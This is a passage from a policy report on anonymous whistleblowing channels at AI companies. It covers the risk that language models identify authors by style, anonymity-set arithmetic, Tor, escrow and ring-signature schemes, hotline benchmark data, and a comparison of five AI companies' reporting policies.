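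Public evidence on newer models is mixed. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It failed to name friends who had published little, but sometimes guessed other members of their social circle. In the discussion of *Claude knows who you are*, a tester with four successes and four failures thought the successes came from the topic rather than the style. In the discussion of *Claude doesn't know who you are*, someone who tried the later Opus 4.8 found that it tended not to guess and was inconsistent when it did. Wrong guesses are also dangerous, because a manager who believes one may punish a colleague who reported nothing.

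AI can also disguise a writer's style. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had language models rewrite blog posts and reviews to hide the author's writing habits, which cut a standard score for identifying authors by 60–70% while keeping the text readable. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, guided the rewriting with an AI agent's reasons for attributing a text to a particular author. Staff at AI companies would be safer using an open model on their own computers. An OpenAI employee who pastes a draft into ChatGPT, for example, sends it to her employer's servers.

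However, rewriting a report doesn't change the facts in it. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) warns that removing names and other explicit identifiers is not enough, because the remaining details can still identify someone.

### Who could have written it?

The anonymity set is the group of people who could have made a given report, based on the available evidence. Suppose five people, including the engineer, knew the test results were missing. With no other clues, the chance that she wrote the report is 1 in 5.

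Now suppose that she and one colleague had already objected in a meeting. If only an objector would report, the chance rises to 1 in 2. More generally, if each objector is w times as likely to have reported as each of the other three, the chance that she wrote it is:

w / (2w + 3)

This gives 20% if w is 1 and 43% if w is 10. Further clues can narrow the possibilities quickly, as this invented example shows. Each row adds a clue to those above it, and the calculation treats the clues as independent.

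| Clue | Chance that she wrote it |
|---|---|
| Five people knew | 20% |
| She and one other had objected (w = 10) | 43% |
| The report mentions a log that only she and two non-objectors had opened | 83% |
| A language model picks her as the likeliest author | 94% |

The last row assumes that the model is three times as likely to pick her when she wrote the report as when a colleague did. Gloire and Mitra's 42% implies roughly that ratio if the model divides its mistakes evenly among the other four candidates. The model's pick is weak evidence alone, but it adds to what managers already suspect.

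With the figures used earlier, the engineer reports anonymously only if q is below 4%. If she expects a 10% chance of dismissal once identified, her chance of being identified must be below 40%. If the percentages in the previous paragraph are taken as that chance, she would report if five people knew and nobody had objected, but not if she had spoken up in the meeting.

A manager who wants revenge also doesn't need to be certain who made the report, and could sideline both objectors, including the one who had nothing to do with it.

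OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised through normal business channels, with the hotline available if that isn't enough. This is sensible advice, because discussion is usually the quickest way to fix a problem. But an employee who follows it may have already objected under her own name, which could make her easier to identify if she later reports the concern anonymously.

### Small teams

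Many AI safety teams are too small to keep a reporter anonymous. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven when the company dissolved it in early 2026. If a report contains something only those seven could have known, each starts with a 14% chance of being the source. Colleagues can narrow it down further because each knows whether they wrote the report themselves, so in a team of two, the other person knows for certain who did.

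People who report as part of a larger group are much harder to identify. AIWI also describes how more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about requests for child sexual abuse material. A journalist can combine several accounts so that no detail identifies one person, which is hard to do in a hotline report with a single author.

The engineer could leave out details that only a few people know, such as the log entry, but an investigator often needs those details. She could also wait until more people have noticed the problem, although the model would stay in use in the meantime.

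A company can enlarge the anonymity set, the group of people who could have sent a given report, without sharing dangerous test results. If hundreds of staff could see a list of required tests, with the date and status of each, any of them might notice that one was missing. Sending the list to them automatically would also help, because the company couldn't narrow down the suspects by checking who had looked it up.

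### The Barclays letter

Someone still has to decide to look for the reporter. In June 2016, a board member of the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter that criticised the recruitment of a senior employee and raised concerns about the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley, who had worked with the man before. Staley considered the letter an unfair attack on a colleague and asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it.

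Colleagues told him he shouldn't try to identify the author. He later came to believe he was free to do so and asked again. The security team got help from a US law enforcement agency but never found the author. The board learned of the attempt in early 2017, after an employee raised it.

In May 2018 Britain's two main financial regulators fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million that December.

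The author stayed anonymous because the letter left few traces. The bank's rules did not stop its most powerful employee from using the security team against the author, even though the letter was partly about him. An AI company could reduce this risk by requiring an independent board member to approve any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter, and by telling security staff to refuse requests without that approval. Approval would be reasonable in some cases, such as when a report contains a threat of violence.

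### Tor, ombudspersons and proof of employment

Stronger systems require less trust in the operator. SecureDrop, which many news organisations use, accepts reports through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several volunteers' computers so that no single computer can identify both the user and the site they are visiting. The source receives a random codename instead of an account, and journalists open the encrypted files on a computer that never connects to the internet. GlobaLeaks, free software that companies and public bodies can run themselves, also works with Tor and gives the source a numerical receipt for checking replies.

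SecureDrop needs dedicated machines and trained staff, and moving files to an offline computer is slow. Tor can also draw attention to its users. In 2013 a Harvard student used it to email hoax bomb threats over the university's wireless network. The network's records showed that he had used Tor shortly before the emails arrived, and he confessed when the FBI questioned him. Tor hid which of its users worldwide had sent the emails, but few of them were on Harvard's network at the time.

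A company can instead appoint an outside ombudsperson, often a lawyer, who learns the reporter's name but withholds it from the company. The ombudsperson can question the reporter, confirm that she works there and remove details that would identify her. But the reporter has to trust someone her employer pays, and a court may order the ombudsperson to reveal her name. In 1997 a US appeals court refused to recognise a legal privilege for the corporate ombudsman at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker.

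An open web form is also vulnerable to pranksters and competitors because anyone can submit a report. Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (2026) that existing tools often provide little more than an anonymous inbox, while EU law also requires channels to restrict who may report, meet deadlines and keep records that auditors can check. Cryptographers have had a partial answer since 2001, when Rivest, Shamir and Tauman described the ring signature in *How to Leak a Secret*. A ring signature proves that one member of a chosen group signed a message without revealing which one. The engineer could use it to prove that she was one of 2,000 employees, provided the others had suitable cryptographic keys, but the contents of her report could still narrow the group to five people.

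### Waiting for a second witness

Being the only accuser is risky, and many people would report if they knew that someone else would too. In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows to address this problem. A person deposits a report with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if someone else deposits a matching one. Until then, the accused doesn't learn that the report exists.

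Callisto, a US non-profit for survivors of sexual assault, built a system that finds matches without letting its operators read the deposits. Rajan, Qin and colleagues described the cryptography in 2018. A survivor enters something that identifies the perpetrator, such as a social media address. Her device and a separate key server turn this into numbers that define a straight line, without the server learning the address:

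y = k + a·x

Deposits that name the same perpetrator each contain only one point on the same line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one deposit doesn't reveal k, the key that unlocks the deposits. Two points determine the line and therefore k. For example, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) give a slope a of 3 and a k of 7. The real system uses a form of arithmetic with very large numbers in which a single point gives no information about k. After a match, a legal counsellor can read the survivors' contact details and explain their options.

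The key server also limits how many names anyone can try. Without it, someone who obtained the database could test every likely name, much as an attacker could test every IP address against EthicsPortal's hashes.

This technique is harder to use at AI companies. Callisto matches an exact identifier, but two employees may describe the same problem differently, one as a missing test and the other as a false safety summary. A person or software has to read both reports to see the connection. Psst, a non-profit that supports tech workers, keeps deposits in a "digital safe", and lawyers can look for connections between them. Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global* reports that Psst also encourages workers to add emails and test results, and uses trusted intermediaries to judge whether a report is credible. Supporting documents make a match more convincing, but copying them may break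 company rules.

An escrow works best when there are many witnesses, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma extra witnesses could make a report less likely. If each witness independently has a 50% chance of making a deposit, the chance of at least two deposits is 89% with six witnesses, 25% with two, and zero with one. The smallest teams therefore get the least from an escrow, even though their members most need protection.

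Waiting is also dangerous if the model is already in use. A depositor could set a date for the escrow to release her report even without a match, though she would then be a lone accuser again. A suspicious manager might also deposit a fake report to see whether it matches a real one. Callisto reduces that danger by sending matches to a counsellor instead of the institution, and an AI escrow would need a similar safeguard.

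### Asking an expert first

Someone who isn't sure she has found a problem may want advice before she reports anything. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched a service for this in December 2024, described in its *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). An insider submits a question anonymously, without including confidential information. Staff vet the question and pass it to independent experts, whose answers come back through the same platform. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the insider and AIWI choose the experts together.

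The engineer could ask whether it is ever reasonable to rely on an earlier model's biological weapons test when launching a nearly identical one. She doesn't have to name her company or say that any test is missing. If three experts say the practice is normal, she may decide to ask the head of testing a friendly question instead of filing a report. If they are alarmed, she has a better reason to risk filing one.

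Experts can judge only the facts an employee gives them. If the danger depends on a secret training method or an unpublished result, a question that leaves it out may get a useless answer. But a very specific question could identify her if her employer ever saw it.

### What anonymity costs

A mailbox makes it easier to question an anonymous reporter, but some difficulty remains. The University of Michigan's *Report Filing Information* warns that an investigation may suffer if the reporter doesn't answer questions. Even when she does, a conversation that would take ten minutes in person may take a week of messages. Each answer also gives investigators more information about who she is.

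Investigators may take an unnamed source less seriously. In an experiment published in 2012, Guthrie, Norman and Rose asked senior internal auditors to assess a whistleblower's allegation, and the auditors judged it less credible when it came through an anonymous channel. Some scepticism is reasonable, since an accuser nobody can identify risks little by lying. But anonymity matters more for a claim that depends on the witness, such as that managers pressured staff to hurry, than for the engineer's claim that there is no record of a test, which anyone with access can check.

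An employee who reports anonymously can protect the chance that her report leads to action by telling investigators exactly where to look. The most useful report might name the test, the model, the dates and the line in the safety summary that appears to be false, but omit how she learned of it. Little of that information would identify her, although access logs may still reveal who she is.

Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An employee who sues usually has to show that her employer knew about her report and that this contributed to her punishment. If she reported anonymously, her manager can say he didn't know she wrote it. US courts have sometimes accepted suspicion instead of knowledge. In a 1994 case about a shoe company, a federal appeals court held that an employer breaks workplace safety law if it fires someone because it suspects her of complaining to the regulator.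 She would still need evidence of the suspicion, such as a message in which managers discuss who wrote the report.

If an employee is punished after reporting anonymously, her report key and password can help her prove that she wrote the report, and the system's timestamps can show that it came before the punishment. Neither proves that her manager knew she wrote it. If she suspects retaliation, she could tell the company in writing that she is the reporter, so that it can't deny knowing this when it takes any later action against her. This won't help with a dismissal that has already happened, and she can't become anonymous again, so she would be wise to speak to a lawyer first.

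## When is a channel really available, and what do corporate hotlines show?

Even a secure channel is useless if the phone line is dead, the web link doesn't work or replies come too late. To find out how common these failures are, Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of 250 randomly chosen large listed US companies. He called the phone numbers, followed the web links and sent nearly all of the companies four questions about possible misconduct.

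At a fifth of the companies he ran into at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected line, a broken web address or an email that bounced. Some obstacles removed anonymity. One company described its email hotline as anonymous but accepted messages only from company accounts. At another, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number. She later used caller ID to ring back, explained that it was the right number after all, and offered to take an anonymous report, even though she already had his phone number.

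The companies did better at replying. More than 90% answered within two weeks, which suggests that companies ignore their hotlines less often than people commonly suspect. But Soltes only asked for guidance, and a company that answers questions may still investigate badly. He also couldn't test 19 companies, some of which put the contact details behind a staff login.

### What an employee needs from a channel

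A web form is always open, but a phone line is open at night only if the company pays someone to answer it. Offering several routes matters because people use them differently. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, 34% of reports came through the web, 25% by phone and 41% by other routes, such as email or a talk with a manager. At the typical organisation, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of phone reports and only 3% of the rest. A company that relied on employees talking to their managers would therefore hear very little from people who want to stay anonymous.

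The channel also has to be open to people who aren't employees. AI companies hire contractors to test models, and a former employee may learn only after leaving that a published test result was false. Both may lack a company login. People outside the workforce, including suppliers and customers, made about 11% of the reports in NAVEX's data. They were more likely than employees to report accounting problems, and close to half of their reports came by phone.

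A channel is available only if employees know it exists. When 21st Century Fox faced allegations that it had ignored a television host's behaviour, it replied that nobody had complained through its hotline. Soltes cites people familiar with the company who said there had been no discussion of a hotline. The company said it had offered one for more than a decade but had only recently begun to "highlight" it.

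Employees should also be able to learn about the channel safely. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that, according to a former insider, managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. An employee could reasonably avoid that training for the same reason she avoids the hotline. If the company puts the instructions on its public website, she can read them at home without anyone knowing.

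A channel's instructions can also discourage anonymity. Soltes found that 13% of companies did this, for example by urging people to give their names, which makes reports easier to investigate. Companies with several recent violations were more likely to discourage anonymity than companies with one, even though a history of violations is a reason to want more reports.

An employee should be able to use the channel before she knows whether anyone broke a rule. The engineer who can't find the biological weapons test has a question, and a form that makes her choose which policy someone violated may put her off. Even compliance staff disagree about what breaks a rule. In one of Soltes's scenarios, a city council member who could influence zoning decisions asks to use the company's car park for his child's school. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer straight away, about half said yes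 and half said no. In another scenario, about holding back invoices, one company saw a form of financial fraud and another saw "simply managing cash flow". Only 8% of the contacts in NAVEX's data were questions rather than allegations, so employees probably don't see most hotlines as places to ask questions.

The last requirement is a prompt answer. One company apologised to Soltes three weeks after he asked about the car park, blaming a mailbox problem. By then an employee would have had to decide without help. In NAVEX's data the typical case took 28 days to close, and even reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property took 16 days. Companies presumably deal with the danger before they close the case, but an AI company can't wait for a typical investigation to end before acting, because a model may launch within days and California allows only 15 days to notify the state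 of a critical safety incident.

### When the complaint is about the people in charge

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, sent its chairman, Kenneth Lay, an unsigned letter warning that accounting scandals could bring the company down. She then met him and advised him not to give the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, because it had worked on some of the deals she had questioned. Lay gave the firm the inquiry anyway. In October it concluded that no wider investigation was needed, and in December Enron went bankrupt.

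Watkins easily reached the top of the company, but her warning failed because the man who received it also chose the investigators, and both he and they had reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. For a complaint about the chief executive, a channel is available only if someone the chief executive doesn't control receives the report and picks the investigator. That person is usually an independent director with the power to hire outside lawyers.

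Complaints about the legal team are harder to route because compliance staff often answer to the company's top lawyer, who also chooses its outside firms. A director handling such a complaint would do better to hire a firm that does no other work for the company.

Some hotlines have passed this test. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a tip that Nestlé's chief executive was in a relationship with an executive who reported to him. An independent law firm confirmed the relationship, and he left in September 2025. At Chemours, a chemical company, an anonymous tip accused top executives of shifting cash flows at the end of the year to reach their bonus targets. The chief executive and the finance chief later resigned, although the company said its review had found no material misstatements.

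We hear about cases like these because the channel worked. If a chief executive suppresses a report, outsiders usually never learn of it. Wells Fargo is an exception. Staff there used the hotline to report the creation of fake customer accounts, and Soltes recounts that officers did not follow up.

Hotline software can keep a report away from the people accused in it, but the engineer's report names nobody, because she doesn't know who wrote or approved the safety summary. If the legal team approved the summary, her report could go to someone with a reason to play it down. A company could guard against this by sending every report about a false safety statement to two people in different departments, one of them an independent director.

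### The law that created the US hotline industry

After accounting scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee its accounts, to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including "confidential, anonymous" ones from employees. Future employees in Watkins's position could therefore report to people who didn't work for the chief executive.

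Section 301 covers only accounting and auditing, so a complaint about a missing biological weapons test would fall outside it. It doesn't apply to privately owned companies, and it lets the companies it does cover design their own channels. Soltes notes that checking whether the hotline works isn't traditionally part of an auditor's job, and that regulators hadn't historically checked either.

Companies also have a financial reason to run a hotline. US sentencing guidelines allow a company's fine to be cut by as much as 95% if it had an effective compliance system when the misconduct happened. This rewards good systems as well as ones that only look good to a prosecutor. Today more than 90% of US companies with at least 1,000 employees have a hotline, according to The D&O Diary. The hotline business got another boost around 2018, when the #MeToo movement led to a surge in harassment complaints.

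It is unclear how much fraud section 301 has exposed. strategy+business, a management magazine, cites research in which whistleblowers exposed 21% of frauds before the act and 16% after it. But the research covered frauds that ended in shareholder lawsuits. If a hotline tip led a company to stop a fraud early, there might be no lawsuit, and the case would be missing from the data.

Two voluntary standards go further than section 301. One is ISO 37002, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2021. It covers wrongdoing of any kind and describes how to receive, assess and address a report, then close the case. Its three principles are trust, impartiality and protection. It offers guidance that a company can adapt, rather than requirements.

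The other standard comes from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, whose *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2022) sets out principles for organisations of every kind. These principles at least match the EU's whistleblowing directive, which requires an organisation to acknowledge a report within seven days, have an impartial person follow it up, and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Transparency International's *A framework for optimal whistleblower protection* introduces a set of 130 questions that a company can use to check itself against the principles.

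A company could answer all 130 questions well and still have a hotline that nobody trusts. Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust* describes the group's newer tool for measuring results, whose indicators include the number and type of reports, users' trust in the system and incidents of retaliation.

### What hotline records show

NAVEX has the largest collection of hotline records. Its latest benchmark covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it gains if companies believe that more reports are better. Its data also cover only NAVEX customers that received at least ten reports in the year.

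The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest rate NAVEX has recorded. At the median, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), a rival vendor, puts the share at 56%.

Investigators fully or partly substantiated 44% of allegations at the median organisation. The rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. The engineer would decide not to report if anonymity cut the chance of action from 30% to 20%, about the same relative drop.

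Some of that gap probably comes from the kinds of problems people report anonymously. About 40% of discrimination reports were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 32% of all discrimination reports. For data privacy reports, the figures were 8% and 74%. Investigators can check both a privacy breach and the engineer's missing test against records, so leaving out her name may hurt her report's chances less than the overall figures suggest.

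The figures may also make anonymous reports look better than they are, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Anonymous reports are presumably more likely to end that way. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing, so the rest never saw any questions investigators had left for them there.

Organisations with 2,500 to 5,999 employees took no action on 20% of substantiated reports. Investigators substantiated only 16% of retaliation complaints, perhaps because a manager's motives are so hard to establish.

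The median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28 in a year. NAVEX suggests possible reasons, including more complex cases and AI tools whose output staff have to check. Anonymous cases took only a few days longer than named ones.

### How many reports should an AI company expect?

At the overall median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, an AI company with 5,000 employees would receive about 83 reports a year (5,000 × 1.65 / 100 = 82.5). Other rates in the benchmark give very different totals. The European rate comes from NAVEX (2025), an announcement of regional figures for 2024.

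| Rate used | Reports per 100 employees | Reports a year at 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Median, all organisations | 1.65 | 83 |
| Median, 2,500–5,999 employees | about 1 | about 50 |
| Median, organisations that count only web and phone reports | 1.06 | 53 |
| Median, organisations that count every route | 2.36 | 118 |
| Europe, 2024 | 0.67 | 34 |
| 10th percentile, all organisations | 0.3 | 15 |
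| 90th percentile, all organisations | 13.6 | 680 |

The best starting point is probably 50, the figure for companies of similar size. The overall median is too high because the data include only organisations with at least ten reports. An organisation with 500 employees needs at least 2 reports per 100 employees to be included, so small organisations with lower rates are left out. The minimum hardly affects a company with 5,000 employees, which needs only 0.2 reports per 100.

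Few of the 50 reports would be about dangerous models. Across the whole dataset, 48% of reports concern workplace conduct, such as bullying or discrimination, which would be 24 of the 50. The closest category to AI safety is product quality and safety, at 0.69%, or about one report every three years. An AI company could easily receive more, because safety is a much bigger part of its work than of the work of the retailers and hospitals that are common among NAVEX's customers. A board therefore can't use the benchmark to judge how many safety reports would be normal.

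### Does a busy hotline mean a healthy company?

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and how likely people are to report them:

reports = problems × share reported

A company with 100 problems whose staff report 80% of them gets 80 reports, the same number as a company with 400 problems whose staff report 20%. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) raises the same question about the surge in sexual harassment claims in 2017, which may have happened because harassment increased or because people became more willing to talk about it.

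Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tried to separate the two explanations by looking at what happened to companies later. They analysed NAVEX's records of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. If the number of reports mainly reflected how much was wrong, companies with more reports should have ended up in more legal trouble.

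Companies whose hotlines were used more had fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the paper, which covered just over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use, which is roughly the gap between an average company and one with more hotline use than five in six companies. Over the next three years, the company with more hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending material lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Over one year, the differences were 3.9% and 8.9%. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that the published paper reports a similar pattern for government fines.

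For example, a company that would otherwise pay $10 million in settlements would pay about $8 million. The proposed explanation is that managers hear about problems early enough to fix them before anyone sues.

But a company whose managers listen to their staff might get plenty of reports and few lawsuits even if the hotline itself made no difference. The companies that used their hotlines most were older and more profitable, and they showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. A subsample suggested that they were also better governed. Researchers can adjust for profits and age, but measuring whether managers listen is much harder.

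Welch also wrote in Security Magazine that companies with active hotlines had 46% fewer negative news stories than companies with little hotline use. A hotline seems unlikely to nearly halve a company's bad press while cutting its lawsuits by only 7%, so the two groups of companies probably differed in other ways.

Record-keeping can also change the number of reports counted. In NAVEX's data, organisations that logged reports from every route had a median reporting rate more than twice that of organisations that logged only web and phone reports. A company could double its rate by recording what managers already hear, even if employees were no more willing to speak.

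So the study is decent evidence that a busy hotline is not, on average, a bad sign. It doesn't show that a company could avoid lawsuits by encouraging more reports, though that seems plausible. The average is also little help in interpreting a sudden jump in reports at one company. If 20 people in one department complain about the same manager in a month, the manager's behavior is a more likely cause than increased trust in the hotline. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that worry AI safety staff, since a company can skip tests for years before anything goes wrong.

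### A year with no reports

In NAVEX's *Research*, a reprint of a 2018 article by Stubben and Welch, compliance officers say that many leadership teams aim for zero hotline reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling anyone about the hotline. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

At a company of 5,000 people, a year without any reports can't plausibly be due to chance. Even at the 10th percentile for reporting rates, a company that size would expect 15. If reports arrive independently, the chance of getting none is e^-15, or about one in three million. Either employees don't know about the channel, they don't trust it, or the company isn't counting the reports it receives.

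Survey results support this. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative found that about 294 of every 1,000 US employees had seen misconduct and reported it, which would be 1,470 people at this company. Even the organisations that count reports made by every route record far fewer. Presumably most people tell a manager, who doesn't record the report.

A year without *safety* reports is much harder to interpret. If the company expects one every three years, it will get none in about 70% of years, however good the channel is. The same goes for small organisations. A 50-person AI lab with a rate of 1 report per 100 employees a year would expect one every two years, so its board could learn almost nothing from a year without any.

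A board could test whether its safety channel works by having an outsider send in a realistic question, as Soltes did. It could also ask staff, in an anonymous survey, whether they had seen a safety problem in the past year and whom they told. If 40 people had seen one and none had used the channel, the board would know not to treat the lack of reports as a sign of safety.

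## What do AI companies offer their staff today?

Until October 2024, no leading AI company had published its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI then released a three-page policy after the outcry over its non-disparagement agreements, and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still keep their full policies private, though all three have answered survey questions about them.

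### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. The compliance team manages it and can send questions to an anonymous reporter, who is free to ignore them.

When someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and then picks an investigation team, typically from compliance, employee relations or security. The investigators discuss their findings with departments such as HR, then agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager. Unless there are special circumstances, the reporter gets an update within 30 days of reporting.

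For some kinds of cases, including harassment and retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated. This check could catch a quick dismissal, but it could miss retaliation that a manager delays until the next performance review.

All of these deadlines are in the policy's misconduct section. Safety concerns get a review instead of a formal investigation, and OpenAI promises people who report them anonymously only that it will follow up and tell them when the review has ended. It may well apply the same deadlines to safety concerns. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said it acknowledges reports within 7 days and gives updates within 30, without making an exception for safety concerns.

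OpenAI's 2026 policy is mostly an improvement on the 2024 one, which had no deadlines and offered feedback only to people who gave their names, case by case. But it drops the rule that prohibited staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. In the new policy, OpenAI promises to respect requests for anonymity, but it doesn't forbid managers to work out who wrote a report from its contents. After the Barclays case, an explicit ban seems worth keeping.

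OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any government body without telling the company first, and gives the California Attorney General's hotline as an example. It mentions protection for public disclosure, such as going to the press, only in its appendix for the European Union, and only in limited circumstances. Its list of outside authorities doesn't include independent safety organisations. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 of sharing confidential information with one such organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

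OpenAI (2026) defends its limits on disclosure by distinguishing between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets, which it says could affect US national security. This distinction is reasonable for stolen model weights but harder to apply to a skipped safety test, because an employee may be unable to explain the problem without describing the test.

The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and others who work for OpenAI. It mentions former employees only in the EU appendix, so former employees outside the EU can't be sure that OpenAI's promises apply to them.

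### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its internal policies on fraud, harassment and other misconduct are unpublished.

Anthropic staff can report a suspected breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy by email or through an outside hotline run by NAVEX. Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside the hotline tool, so a reporter who switches to email to answer a question gives up that guarantee. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy, but a reporter can ask for the report to go to another leader.

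When the policy came out, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, and complaints about him were to go to the company's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Both co-founded the company. They probably know more about the Responsible Scaling Policy than any outside lawyer, but they also have a great deal to lose if a launch goes badly.

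The board provides a partial check because it receives updates on reports every quarter. If reports arrive at random times, the average wait for the next update is about six and a half weeks. Unless someone alerts them sooner, directors could wait weeks to hear about a report on a model that is already in use.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute that the revision added reporting channels, aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP and let employees ask informally about possible breaches. The informal option should suit people who aren't sure they have found a problem, but they need to know that asking a question doesn't count as a report or start the formal procedure.

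Anthropic has changed the RSP again since then, so an employee who suspects a breach has to check which version applied at the time.

Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews. AIWI described this as a first for a leading AI company, and credited Anthropic with publishing the policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Crediting it with acting without regulatory pressure is a little generous, since California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous channel, took effect the following month. But the law didn't require Anthropic to publish its policy.

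Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on what they ask departing staff to sign. Anthropic says its agreements contain no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter someone from disclosing a safety risk. OpenAI says its confidentiality clauses can limit public disclosure but not reports to the company or a regulator. It also says it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree not to criticise each other.

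### What the other companies disclose

Google publishes a code of conduct that lists ways to raise a concern and promises no retaliation, including for its extended workforce. The detailed policies are internal, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which prints companies' answers to 16 questions. Google DeepMind described the most ambitious deadlines. It said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that people who report a concern may go to a regulator if it misses a deadline. In 2026 it told the institute that nothing had changed.

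Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only its staff can read, and a public code of conduct that summarises it. Meta did not answer the 2025 survey, as Fortune (2025) noted, but it answered the 2026 one. It said it was developing a separate procedure for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework, with an option to stay anonymous. These reports would eventually go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A report that a test was skipped to meet a launch date could therefore reach the executive in charge of the launch.

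xAI gave the weakest answers of the companies that filled in the whistleblowing section in 2025. It said that its policy covered violations of the law but none of the listed safety concerns, such as breaches of its own safety framework or pressure to suppress a concern. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the people making them. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and SpaceX has bought it since it gave those answers, so they may be out of date.

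The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of companies that are open about their internal reporting systems, though Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. The institute says such companies publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, which none of the five companies in the table does.

An asterisk in the table marks a company's own survey answer, which outsiders can't check against a published policy.

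| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Only for breaches of the RSP | Code of conduct only | Code of conduct only | No |
| Anonymous two-way channel | Yes | Yes | Anonymous reports*; two-way contact unclear | Anonymous reports; two-way contact unclear | Anonymous reports*; two-way contact unclear |
| Who receives reports | Compliance, or other teams for misconduct | Responsible Scaling Officer, or another leader on request | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party* | Governance group and two AI leaders, under the planned AI procedure* | Manager, HR or legal* |
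| Independence | Compliance's distance from legal and executives is unclear | An executive by default, with quarterly updates to the board | Board, compliance or legal, and HR share oversight* | AI leaders are among the final recipients* | Compliance or legal oversees it* |
| Deadlines | 2 business days to acknowledge and 30 days for an update, stated for misconduct | None published | 7, 30 and 90 days* | None given | None* |
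| Safety concerns covered | Yes, with a review instead of a formal investigation | Breaches of the RSP; other concerns under private policies | Yes* | Yes*; AI procedure in development | Only violations of law* |
| Enforceability | No clearly binding promise beyond the law | Legal basis unclear | Policy is private | Policy is private | Policy is private |
| Published statistics | None | None | None | None | None |

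In the survey, all five companies chose the strongest available answer on independence, saying that their investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval. But when another question asked how investigators get technical expertise, only Google DeepMind said it had a budget for outside AI experts that management did not need to approve. Investigators are not very independent if they are free to hire an expert but have to ask management for the money.

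### AIWI's review of OpenAI

AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders with concerns, reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Its outside reviewers included an employment lawyer and the academic who led work on the ISO 37002 standard. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, then compared them with the policy's 2026 text.

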